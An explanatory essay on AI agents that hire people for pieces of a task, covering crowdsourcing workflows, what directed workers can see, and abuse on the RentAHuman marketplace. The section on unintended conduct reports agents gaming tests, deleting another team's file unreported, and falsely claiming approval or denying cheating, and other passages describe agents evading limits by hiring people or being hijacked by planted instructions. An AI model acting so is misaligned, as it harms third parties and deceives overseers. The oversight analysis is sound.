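# When AI agents direct people: what oversight the people keep and whether they can detect a misaligned goal

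## What does it mean for an AI agent to use a person as a subroutine?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions toward a goal someone has given it. It might search the web, write and run code, send messages or spend money. Many goals include a step that software cannot do, such as photographing a building or signing for a parcel. The agent can post that step as a job, pay whoever does it and continue with the result. At least one online marketplace, RentAHuman, exists for agents to hire people in this way.

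A directing agent is an AI system that plans toward a goal and assigns parts of the plan to people. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gave it the goal. A directed worker carries out part of a plan without having set the goal, whether the part came from a directing agent or from simpler software such as a scheduling program. A piece is a part small enough for one worker, and the brief is the instructions and context that come with it. The overall goal is the purpose of the whole plan, which may be quite different from the apparent purpose of any one piece.

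Programmers call such a step a subroutine. A program calls a subroutine by name, gives it the input it needs, waits, and uses the result regardless of how the subroutine produced it. The short program below arranges a delivery, and one of its subroutines sends a question to a person.

```
function deliver(parcel, address):
    route  = find_route(address)
    answer = ask_person("Go to " + address + ". Is the side gate unlocked?", pay = 8)
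    if answer == "yes":
        send_van(route, parcel, "leave behind the side gate")
    else:
        send_van(route, parcel, "ring at the front door")
```

The program calls `find_route`, which runs software, the same way it calls `ask_person`, which sends a worker down a street. The worker sees an address, a question about a gate and a fee of eight dollars, but not the lines of the program that cover the parcel, the van and the decision that depends on the answer. Someone could replace those lines with a plan to burgle the house without changing a word of the worker's brief.

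### Where the idea comes from

The phrase goes back at least to Little, Chilton and colleagues' *TurKit* (2009), a short MIT workshop paper on a toolkit for writing such programs. According to the abstract, the toolkit "effectively uses MTurk workers as subroutines". MTurk is Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where requesters post small tasks and workers choose which ones to do, usually for a few cents each. A program can post the tasks and collect the answers without any person on the requesting side. According to *From Crowd Labor to Cloud Labor*, Amazon built the service for its own use. Its website was full of duplicate product pages, and its engineers thought AI could not solve the problem, so the company turned to people.

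In one of the first demonstrations, Little and colleagues offered workers five cents to help decipher a passage of deliberately terrible handwriting. Other workers voted on whether each attempt was an improvement, and the winning text went to the next worker. The program got about 90% of the words right, according to Little (2011), *Programming with Human Computation*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the project. The workers didn't need to know why anyone wanted the passage read. A later, longer paper on the toolkit by Little, Chilton and colleagues reported that typical tasks paid 1 to 10 cents and took between 30 seconds and an hour, so a person is a usable subroutine but slow and expensive compared with software.

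In all these cases, a human programmer decided which steps went to people. Little already imagined a program that would break down problems and hand out the parts by itself, and saw that it would raise the question "who is at the top telling the system what to do?" Little hoped the answer would be everyone, with each person hiring others for their own projects and working on other people's in return.

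Language models have since made such programs practical. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model breaks a task into steps and decides when to call on a person, using a profile of what the person can do, what they know and what they have authority to decide. In a study, 32 participants planned trips or outlined stories. The results were better than with an ordinary arrangement in which the person led and the AI assisted, and participants reported a lower workload on the planning task. This is decent evidence that an AI system can direct people usefully, but weaker evidence about directed workers, because the participants, unlike the person checking the gate, knew what the finished itinerary or story was for and worked on it from start to finish.

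The comparison with a subroutine is also imperfect because, as Tang and colleagues note, people, unlike software tools, may refuse, negotiate, take an unpredictable time and give different answers to the same question. Nor does every job an agent gives a person resemble the gate question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, reserves the word "delegation" for something larger than a subroutine call, in which responsibility and authority are passed on along with the task. An agent that hires someone to organise a conference has to leave them a good deal of discretion, and an organiser with discretion learns a lot about what the conference is for. A person used as a subroutine has the least discretion and knows the least about the purpose of the work.

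### Setting the goal, approving actions, carrying out pieces

People often say that an automated system has a "human in the loop" as reassurance, but how reassuring this is depends on the human's role. In the delivery example, the operator who wants the parcel delivered sets the goal, a supervisor might review and approve each van booking before it goes through, and the worker at the gate carries out part of the task. All three are humans in the loop, and one person can hold more than one of these roles, as when an employee approves some of an agent's actions and carries out others.

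The supervisor can stop the van by refusing, but a worker's refusal stops very little, since two more lines of code would make the program ask somebody else whenever a worker declines. The supervisor also sees the details needed to judge the action (this parcel, this address, this van) and is there to be critical, while the worker sees only the brief and is there to get the task done. What tends to follow is described by a term that Tomašev and colleagues take from research on organisations, the "zone of indifference", meaning the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority will carry out without much thought about their merits. They worry mainly about AI systems that pass instructions down a long chain, each one complying because nothing in the request looks forbidden. But the concept comes from human organisations, and a person at the bottom of such a chain seems at least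 as exposed to the problem.

Adding a human to the loop can make a system more dangerous if the human takes direction from the agent, because a directed worker extends what the agent can do, whereas an approver limits it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, notes that an agent can get around the technical limits on its own software by buying physical presence, access that depends on someone's identity, or social influence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, makes the same point about crime. An agent that hires people gains the ability to drive cars and move objects, and responsibility is spread thinly across the chain from user to agent to worker.

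Approval can still fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes requests that come too often, are too technical to follow, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and people who get used to clicking yes. But an approver who fails has at least had the chance to stop something, and a directed worker may not have had that chance.

Existing scales of AI autonomy do not help much here, because they describe the relation between an agent and its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the first level, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, a consultant and an approver, and at the last, only an observer. The paper defines the user as whoever issues the initial request. It gives the example of a chatbot that consults a specialised medical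 agent, which may ask the chatbot questions but does not become its user by doing so. The same reasoning applies to a person in the medical agent's position. A worker directed by an agent did not issue the initial request and so has no place on the scale, however much of the work they do.

People seem to understand the difference between taking part and being in charge when asked about it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to use agents, participants made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved, how much the AI should lead and who should hold authority over consequential decisions. However, they were considering delegating to an agent rather than being hired by one.

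### What a bad goal looks like from below

If something is wrong with the plan behind the gate question, the worker's chances of finding out depend a good deal on what has gone wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, sorts the risks of advanced AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user tells the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing that it will. A fourth group covers harms that arise from the interaction of many parties, with no single one at fault. These definitions refer to the developer's intentions, but the operator is a more useful reference point for a directed worker, so a misaligned goal here means an overall goal that the agent pursues and that its operator did not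 intend or would not approve.

The signs that each of these might leave for a worker are inferred from the definitions. A malicious operator, such as a burglar who uses an agent to find out about the gate, does not want the worker to know why the information is needed. The plan may require things that honest plans rarely do, such as an account in the worker's own name, a security code read out over the phone or a promise to tell nobody. The operator may also be hard to identify, or the pay too high for the work. Asking for an explanation will probably produce a cover story, and contacting the operator directly will not help, because the malicious goal is the operator's own.

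When an agent has a misaligned goal, its operator may still be a legitimate delivery company whose name, contract and payment all check out. Suppose the company wants customers to receive their parcels, but the agent aims to get parcels marked as delivered and has found that dumping them behind unlocked gates is the quickest way to do it. The worker may notice a mismatch between the task and what the company would plausibly want, such as a request to skip a check, alter a record, or keep something from the company's own staff. If the worker has a number for the company, a call could settle the matter more reliably than asking the agent.

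An agent that has made a mistake has nothing to hide, and the worker may easily notice that the address does not exist, the house has no side gate, or the instructions contradict each other. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A technician standing next to the line might well know. Directed workers have the best chance of helping with this kind of error, because the agent often lacks local knowledge that they have, and a simple question to the agent may be enough to correct it.

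These cases can overlap. Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned agent might recruit a malicious person, and a worker who sees an odd instruction may be unable to tell whether it reflects malice, misalignment or a typing error. A bad goal may also leave no visible sign. In an example Little repeats from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, children play an online game that involves recognising faces, and a government uses the results to identify protesters it wants to imprison. Nothing about the game would look wrong to a child. Little replied that companies also hide harmful operations from their employees, and that online labour markets at least leave a digital trail in which someone might detect a pattern. That is fair, but the trail helps an investigator who can put many pieces together, not a worker who has only one.

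### Unintended conduct in current models

There is a good deal of recent evidence on whether AI agents do things that their operators did not want, most of it about cheating on tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

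Similar conduct occurs outside tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A worker directed by an agent could likewise ask whether anyone had approved an odd instruction and be falsely told that someone had.

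Questioning the agent afterwards may not help either. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of cyber skills, and every model it checked tried to cheat without being prompted to. Most of them would not admit it when asked, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, which reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The institute regards its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

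These percentages show that an agent can depart from its operator's wishes and give a false account of what it did, which is when having another person watching would be most useful. They don't measure the chance that an agent directing people has a misaligned goal. The agents in these studies were writing code or attacking test networks, not hiring people, and a shortcut on one task is much less serious than a bad plan. The newest models also vary so widely that an average would mean little.

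Suppose the agent in the shared file store had been unable to delete the file itself and had paid a technician to do it. The technician would have been the first human in a position to notice a problem. Whether that would have helped the other team depends on two things. The first is what oversight the technician keeps, which includes whether they can ask what the deletion is for, refuse it, stop it or report it to someone who can. The second is whether they could tell that the overall goal had gone wrong when they saw only their part of the task and the instructions for it.

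## How is work divided, and how much does each worker see?

How much of a plan a worker can see depends mainly on the workflow, meaning the rules for dividing the work, ordering the pieces and combining the results. From about 2009, researchers designed many workflows for Mechanical Turk and similar platforms and recorded in detail what they showed each worker. In almost all of these workflows, a person wrote the plan and software only carried it out, so they are better evidence about what directed workers see than about how an AI system would plan. When the researchers withheld information, it was usually because a worker with less to read finishes sooner and costs less, and seldom to keep it secret.

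### Loops of writing and voting

TurKit, the MIT toolkit for programs that hire people, alternates between two kinds of task. In a creation task a worker writes something, and in a decision task workers compare or rate what others have written. In an example from Little and colleagues, the first worker described a photograph of lightning in twelve words. The second saw the photograph and the description and tried to improve the wording. Five others compared the two versions, four of them preferred the new one, and the program passed it on to a third worker. When the fourth version got only one vote out of five, the program discarded it and gave the fifth worker the third version. Each writer saw the picture and the best text so far, but not the rejected attempts, the number of rounds left or what the description was for.

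A program like this can run for days, and a crash halfway through could lose work that the requester has already paid for. The toolkit addresses this with crash-and-rerun programming. Whenever a worker finishes a task, the program saves the answer in a database. If the next answer isn't ready, the program stops and later starts again from the first line. It reuses the saved answers instead of paying for them twice, so it quickly gets back to where it left off.

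The programmer can rewrite the rest of the program during one of these stops. Little and colleagues count this as one of the benefits, since the programmer can write the first part, look at what the workers produce, and then decide what to do with it. A worker who asks what a piece is for may therefore be told, truthfully, that nobody has decided yet.

Because the program carries every message between workers, the programmer controls what each one learns from the others. Manal Dia, a master's student at MIT, used the toolkit for an experiment in which a line of people guessed whether the sum of a set of numbers was positive or negative. Each person saw only their place in the line, one of the numbers and the guess of the person before them. Phillip Isola, a doctoral student, showed workers a list of animals and asked them to move one, then had other workers choose the best ordering. Isola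 didn't tell anyone what the order should be, because he wanted to find out which features people would sort by on their own. In one run the animals ended up in alphabetical order.

Workers who see more of each other's work do not always do better. Little compared loops like the one about lightning, where each worker builds on the previous worker's result, with parallel workflows, where every worker starts from nothing. After six rounds, image descriptions from the loops scored an average of 7.9 out of 10, and the parallel ones scored 7.4. But when workers tried to read blurred text, those in the loops seemed reluctant to change an earlier worker's wrong guess. On one passage, the workers who could not see each other's guesses did much better.

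Little also built a larger system for typing up handwritten medical forms. Some workers drew rectangles around the places where handwriting would appear, others labelled the rectangles, and others typed out the contents. Each typist saw a single field and its label, which Little included in case it helped them read the handwriting. This narrow view also helps protect the patient's privacy.

### Shortening one paragraph

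*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) lets writers hire Mechanical Turk workers from within Microsoft Word. When a writer selects a passage that is too long and presses a button, a tool called Shortn hires people to trim it. Its workflow, Find-Fix-Verify, separates the work into finding a problem, fixing it and checking the fix. One test text was a blog post about magazine publishers and the iPad, which contained the wordy phrase "are going to have to". The tasks for a paragraph like that look like this:

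| Stage | Workers | Pay | What each worker sees | What each worker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | up to 10 | 8 cents | One paragraph | Marks passages that could be shorter |
| Fix | up to 5 for each passage | 5 cents | The same paragraph with one passage highlighted | Rewrites that passage and votes on whether to cut it entirely |
| Verify | up to 5 for each passage, none of them from its Fix stage | 4 cents | The suggested rewrites, with every change from the original marked | Picks out rewrites with bad spelling, grammar or style, and rewrites that change the meaning |

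Suppose two of the ten people in the Find stage mark "are going to have to". That just meets the 20% needed for the phrase to go forward. People in the Fix stage might suggest "must" or "will need to", and a majority vote in the Verify stage removes bad suggestions. The writer then chooses a length with a slider, and the software finds a combination of the surviving edits that fits.

None of these tasks includes the other paragraphs of the post, the reason it has to be shorter or the edits that others are making to the same paragraph. Software puts the final version together, so the writer may end up with one that no worker has read. In the test, 158 workers shortened a 272-word post by about a sixth, at a total cost of $4.57. None of them could change the plan. The writer chose the text, the researchers had fixed the stages, and if a stage filled up slowly, the program moved on once it had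 a minimum number of workers.

Seeing only part of the work also causes mistakes. In a technical paragraph, two parallel phrases each had an explanation in brackets. One worker kept the first phrase and cut its explanation, while another cut the second phrase and kept its explanation. Either cut would have been fine if both workers had made it, but neither could see what the other was doing.

Bernstein and colleagues divided the work this way because, as a rule of thumb, about 30% of what people produced on open-ended tasks was poor. They describe two kinds of troublesome worker. The Lazy Turker does the least that will earn the fee, such as correcting one letter in a paragraph full of mistakes. The Eager Beaver does too much, such as by offering ten synonyms for a single word, reformatting paragraphs or leaving extra comments in the document. Find-Fix-Verify restrains both. But a worker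 might also use an extra comment to say that something about the job seems wrong, and a system that filters out comments as clutter will filter out those warnings too.

### What quality control checks

Voting works because several people who cannot see each other's answers are unlikely to make the same mistake. In a test of Soylent's proofreading tool, 28 of the 62 corrections workers suggested were ungrammatical, but after the vote the tool had fixed 29 of the 33 errors it had found. Voters also make mistakes. When workers checked Shortn's suggested edits, they caught 19 of the 37 ungrammatical ones and rejected 15 that were fine.

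Requesters also slip in test questions whose answers they already know. A worker who gets one wrong probably isn't reading. Bernstein and colleagues mention an earlier study that asked workers questions such as how many sections an article had, which nobody could answer without at least looking at it. A simpler method is to have somebody review the finished piece and either accept it or send it back.

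Each of these methods checks a piece of work against its instructions. Suppose the paragraph to be shortened comes from a letter that a landlord has no right to send, telling tenants they must leave by Friday. Workers in the Verify stage would reject a version that had a spelling mistake or gave the wrong day, but they would approve a short, clear, accurate one because it meets the instructions. Nobody asks them whether the letter should be sent, and their careful work makes it more effective.

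In a harmless example from Little's experiments, workers invented names for fictitious companies from short descriptions, and other workers rated the names. Using fictitious companies made no difference to the ratings, which measured how good the names were.

A worker who objects to a task of this kind has few ways to show it. If they type the objection into the answer box, the voters will probably reject it as a bad answer, and if they leave, someone else takes the task. The requester will see a poor submission or a slightly slower job, neither of which looks like a warning.

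### When workers do the dividing

Workers can also take over some of the planning. One popular method, modeled on how programmers spread a large calculation over many computers, has three steps called partition, map and reduce. To produce an encyclopedia article, one worker writes an outline (partition). For each heading, several others each find one fact (map), and another worker turns those facts into a paragraph (reduce). The program then joins the paragraphs. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, by Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, cites simple encyclopedia entries as something crowds can write this way.

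The worker who writes the outline knows the subject of the article and decides what it will cover. A worker looking for a fact about a city's transport may know little more than the name of the city and the heading. If the outline is bad, later workers still have to work from it, because they cannot send it back in the basic version of the workflow. The requester decides the order of the steps and can add others, such as a vote on several outlines.

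A system called Turkomatic had crowd workers design the workflow themselves. A worker who receives a task that is too big divides it into smaller ones for other workers, who can divide them again. The first worker has to read the whole request to split it sensibly, but someone three divisions further down may see as little of it as a Soylent worker sees of a document when shortening a phrase.

Workers who divide a task have a good deal of say over how to reach the goal but none over whether to pursue it, because the requester settled that before posting the first task. This limits how much oversight people gain from being involved in planning. If the request is to persuade tenants to leave by Friday, a worker could divide it into finding the tenants' names, drafting a letter and arranging its delivery, and do all of this well, with no way to ask whether the eviction was lawful.

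### Experts with a shared plan

Some jobs are hard to divide into one-minute tasks that anyone can do. Designing an app, for example, takes several kinds of expertise, and each step depends on the result of the last. For such jobs, Retelny and colleagues proposed the flash team, a small group of experts hired for about a day from oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers. A flash team's plan is a chain of blocks, each of which specifies an input, a task and an output. In one block, a researcher reports on the usability problems in a rough sketch of a screen. In the next, a designer uses the report to revise the sketch.

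These experts saw far more than the people who shortened paragraphs. The platform, Foundry, showed them a timeline of the whole project, the details of the current block and the start of their next task. They also had a chat window and a shared folder. Retelny and colleagues deliberately made the larger goal visible, partly because they thought it would motivate people.

The requester kept most of the control over the plan and could pause the work, restructure it and restart it. In each block, one worker temporarily led the others and could ask the requester to approve more people. In practice, this worker could have considerable power over colleagues. On an animation project, the director fired the illustrator after an argument about artistic direction and found another one.

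To test the approach, Retelny and colleagues hired 22 experts, divided them into six teams, and asked each team to turn a sketch of a party-planning app into working software. Three teams got a workflow, while the other three got the same tools, including the chat, but had to make their own plan. The teams with a workflow needed 13 hours of paid work on average, against almost 24 for the others. The self-managed teams put steps in the wrong order, and their members often invented work while waiting for someone else to finish.

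The comparison covered only six teams, and the result is less clear than it sounds. A self-managed team finished soonest by the clock, in under 12 and a half hours, with more than 29 hours of paid work. No team had a human project manager, and Retelny and colleagues say that this comparison still needs to be made. Still, a shared plan seems to have helped, and the teams that worked most efficiently could also see what they were building.

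In complex work, fixed plans often turn out to be wrong because people learn things along the way that nobody knew at the start. For example, a test with users might show that the whole idea behind a sketch is confusing, but the next block allows only small corrections. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine took up this problem in a later paper, *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*. 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a page of study notes on research of this kind, says that strict workflows stopped workers from switching to a better solution even when they had found one. Because each person could complete a step alone, the workflow also encouraged them to think about their own responsibilities rather than the final product. Teams organised by role could talk to one another and change course together.

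The second finding matters more for oversight, because a worker who thinks only about their own step may never question the goal, even if it is on a timeline in front of them.

In the same research, 1cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021) describes the aim as a balance between structure and flexibility. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) suggests a panic button for workers who think a task needs changing, a way to return work to an earlier stage, and a project manager who responds to both. It also suggests teaching workers how the workflow is structured and what it assumes. These suggestions are meant for badly designed tasks, but a panic button could work just as well for a worker who thinks the goal itself is wrong, as long as it reaches someone who is free to reconsider the goal.

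Valentine, Retelny and colleagues argue in *Flash Organizations* that workflows made of tiny tasks suit only goals that are simple and modular enough for someone to plan every step in advance. Their system gives crowd workers roles, teams and a hierarchy so that the plan can change as the work goes on.

### When a language model does the dividing

Foundry included a simple planner. A user could enter what they had and what they wanted, and the planner would search the blocks from past projects for a chain connecting the two. Retelny and colleagues give the example of someone who has a photograph of themselves and wants to appear as a character in a video game. The planner found a fashion designer's block from a theatre project that could turn the photograph into a clothing sketch, an illustrator's block from an eBook project that could turn the sketch into a drawing, and a block from a product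 mock-up that could turn the drawing into a 3D model. The user could review the team before hiring anyone. This planner could only join blocks that people had already written, whereas a language model can invent a new step and write the instructions for it.

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to compare crowdsourcing with chains of calls to a language model, and finds that designers use many of the same techniques for both. For instance, they can get more varied results by asking either a crowd or a model for several answers to the same question. So an agent could run something like Find-Fix-Verify with models in most roles and a person only where it needs one. That person would have few or no human colleagues to compare notes with.

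A language model writes its briefs in ordinary language, and Soylent offers some evidence of how well workers understand such requests from other people. One of its tools let users type any request and send it to the crowd. In a test with ten users and one of the researchers, 88% of the workers understood what the user wanted and made a good-faith effort, and about 71% of the results were free of errors. Requests with two parts caused the most misunderstandings. When users asked for a picture and for proof that its licence allowed reuse, some workers supplied only the picture. Workers would probably also miss an important condition that an agent put in the middle of a brief.

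Briefs of this kind are also harder to inspect. In a fixed workflow, everyone at the same stage gets the same instructions, so a reviewer only has to read them once. An agent can write a new brief for every worker, each giving a different reason for the work. To check the plan, a reviewer would have to collect and compare the briefs.

The agent can also change the plan after every result. A programmer using TurKit could do this by stopping to rewrite the script, but an agent can do it in seconds without involving anyone. This partly solves the problem with fixed workflows, because the plan can adapt when somebody discovers that it is wrong. But the agent makes the change, and the worker who made the discovery may never hear what the agent did with it. A description of the overall plan may also be out of date within hours.

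The worker may gain most from being able to talk to the agent. Soylent's workers failed to correct "GUI" to "GUIs" in one test paragraph because they had a box for their answer but no obvious way to ask what a GUI was. A worker directed by an agent can ask, but this helps more with honest mistakes, like the missing side gate, than with a bad goal, because the answer comes from the system that made the plan. Members of a flash team could ask the requester questions through the chat.

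Valentine and Bernstein, who have since written a book about flash teams, suggest using AI to recruit members, help the team evolve and help manage it. In a Stanford HAI interview, Valentine acknowledges that people can use flash teams, like any management system, in exploitative or coercive ways. An AI manager could keep Foundry's shared timeline and let everyone watch the plan change. It could also run the same project by sending each expert separate messages, and the experts might well finish the app without knowing that a timeline existed.

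## What do AI agents ask of people on open marketplaces?

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is the best-documented site where an AI agent can hire strangers. Software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani created it. Liteplo wrote the code in about a day and a half, according to The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first jobs: $100 for holding a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign", $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and a request to collect a registered package from a post office.

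### From listing to payment

An agent can reach RentAHuman through the site's API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another. It can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering such commands to an AI model as tools. To connect through MCP, the operator installs a small program from RentAHuman. The agent then registers its own account or uses a code that links it to a human operator. Sazabi, whose software connects agents to outside services, warns customers that a RentAHuman key can be used to hire workers and trigger payments, and gives them a read-only switch to prevent this.

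Suppose an agent needs to find out whether the side gate in the delivery example is unlocked. It can search profiles by skill, location and rate and message a worker directly, or it can post a listing, which the site calls a bounty. The listing gives the task, the pay for each worker, the number of workers needed and the proof required. People apply, the agent picks one, and the pay is set aside in escrow until the job is done. The worker goes to the gate, sends back a photograph and receives the money once the requester approves it. Requesters can pay by card or in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*.

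RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, tells requesters to confirm that the worker did the task exactly as requested. Like the checks on crowdsourced work, this compares a piece of work with its instructions. The requester never has to say what the work is for. The worker also can't tell whether a person read the listing before it was posted, or whether the agent's read-only switch was ever on.

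### The first 303 listings

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 listings that the site's public API returned on 20 February and sorted them by how the requester had logged in. Each listing carries an account identifier whose first few letters depend on the type of login, and requesters apparently cannot fake those letters. By this measure, 47 listings came through MCP, 52 through an API key and 204 through the ordinary website. The first two groups, which the study calls programmatic channels, make up 99 listings, or 32.7%. Five accounts posted 49 of those 99.

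Several signs suggested that software was posting the listings. The busiest account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Across the programmatic channels, 42% of consecutive listings appeared less than a minute apart, compared with 17% on the website. Many titles were nearly identical. Some listings also gave a web address where workers were to send their results for a program to collect. In at least one case the address was 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the result to their own phone or laptop. A careful reader would probably have caught this error, so its presence is fairly good evidence that nobody read the listing carefully.

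But automated posting doesn't require an autonomous agent. A short script with no AI in it can post 20 listings in ten minutes, and a person using an MCP connection may approve every listing. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge both possibilities. They call 32.7% a lower bound because a bot that operates a web browser would count as an ordinary website user. This is a reasonable lower bound for automated posting, but the share posted by agents acting on their own could be higher or much lower.

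The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. Although the site advertised physical work, 91.7% of listings allowed remote work. Some of the programmatic listings read as if an agent wrote them. One offered a 3D modeller $90 to design a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body". An account called Cursor Agent, apparently a coding assistant, tried to hire people for parts of a software project. Another, called Clawdia, asked for somebody to meet a particular person outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

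### Six kinds of abuse

The two researchers separately read every listing, marked those relevant to security and sorted them into six classes. They disagreed on whether 24 listings were relevant to security. When discussion did not settle a case, they counted it as harmless.

| Class | Listings | What the worker would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Check facts about a place, an organisation or a person |
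| Account fraud | 8 | Open accounts for somebody else to use |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow or comment for pay |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join financial services through the requester's referral link |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Stand in for another person professionally |
| Help with security codes | 1 | Help get past a login check |

The abuse classes add up to 35 listings, but the paper later counts 51 abusive listings when it tests simple screening rules, and it does not explain the difference. The abusive share was therefore somewhere between 12% and 17%. The abstract gives $25 as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all the listings. The class medians run from $1 for social media manipulation to $60 an hour for identity proxy, and most of the abuse cost less than $25.

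The largest class is also the hardest to judge. Seven of its twelve listings came from one automated project, GroundAssist, which paid people to phone a public library, ask about its opening hours and report the answer. The coders also marked the soft drink job in Barcelona as relevant to security. Either job could help criminals learn where people are or when a building is empty, but either could just as easily be harmless.

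For the question of misaligned goals, it matters more whose goal was bad. Mehta and Deshkumar consider three cases: a malicious person using the site's automation, an agent doing things its operator did not approve, and an agent hijacked by an outsider who planted instructions in text it reads. They found direct evidence only of malicious people, and no sign of hijacking. They offer Cursor Agent and Clawdia as suggestive evidence of agents acting without approval. This evidence is weak because nothing in either case shows that the operator would have objected. A developer may well have told the coding assistant to find help. The study shows that a misaligned agent could hire people cheaply, but it does not contain a clear case of one doing so.

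### What a worker could find out

Each listing had a field for the type of requester, which was set to "human" in 300 of the 303. According to the paper, these included every listing from the programmatic channels, but that can't be quite right, because the paper also describes an account called OmegaAI Bot that posted through the API with the label "other", which only two listings had. Workers would have learned nothing useful from the field. The display name was not much more useful, since the busiest MCP account appeared at different times as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Several of the abusive listings had the site's "certified" badge.

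With an accurate label, the worker would have known who was asking but not why. Someone who phones the library for GroundAssist knows the number to dial, the question to ask and where to send the answer, but not what the answer is for. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), published in El País, describes a more recent listing in Porto that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Somebody did it, although the listing included no reason for the walk, just instructions to respect other people and not to block the entrances.

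Some of the bad listings were much easier to recognise. One identity proxy listing asked for "discretion and confidentiality at all times", and some account fraud listings included shared passwords. A malicious operator is likely to leave signs like these. Still, one account fraud listing drew 87 applications, and one connected with identity proxy drew 72. These numbers are weak evidence that the applicants would have gone through with it, because applying takes little effort and some of them may not have read the listing closely or understood what it meant.

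Requesters often wanted to know a good deal about workers, who could find out little about them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a later and larger set of 779 listings, collected on 31 May. Two coders recorded what each listing required as proof of the work, and a third settled disagreements. Of the listings, 37% required photographs, 31% required evidence of the worker's identity, and 24% required the use of an outside account, such as a social media profile. About one in five asked for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. YeckehZaare designed a scale from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more requirements or more exposing ones, and 56% of listings scored 4 or 5.

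The scale measures the requirements in listings, not what workers handed over, and some of those requirements may have been part of the task itself. The exchange is still lopsided, because a worker may have to prove who they are to a requester whose description of itself nobody can verify. If the work served a crime, investigators will follow the photographs and accounts to the worker first.

### Looking for work

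Far more people wanted jobs than got them, whichever of the paper's inconsistent figures is used. In February, the 303 listings had 12,049 places, because a single listing can ask for hundreds of workers. The paper reports that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, which cannot be right because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 is probably the number of places filled, or about 2.4% of the total, but a table in the paper gives 0.8%. The text and the table also give different totals for applications, one 50,953 and the other 29,953.

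Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters got work without paying for it. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, then followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A single trial is not enough to establish how common this is, and requesters on a new site may close listings because they have lost interest. But if the pattern is real, escrow protects workers less than it seems to, because requesters can get the work before the platform holds any money.

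Reece Rogers of WIRED had much the same experience, spending two days on the site and earning nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent approached Rogers even at $5 an hour. An agent called Adi did offer $110 for delivering flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent ten messages in 24 hours and followed up by email. A human manager would find that much chasing tedious, but it takes an agent almost no effort, so a worker who has doubts may have to say no many times.

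David Montgomery, an AI engineer in Denver, had one of the most viewed profiles on the site and received mostly spam, some of it with dangerous links. The Debrief quotes Montgomery as saying there were "(a) few legit things floating around". An application for a $1 job upvoting a social media post got no reply.

### Are agents really doing the hiring?

Some researchers doubted from the start that AI was hiring anyone on RentAHuman. Chris Benner, who studies technological change at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told reporters that people were building the agents, instructing them to hire, and paying the workers. Benner thought the site felt like a gimmick. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, saw little difference between the site and older ones such as TaskRabbit and Upwork, where people could already use AI to hire workers. Wellman thought RentAHuman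 had only made connecting an agent slightly simpler.

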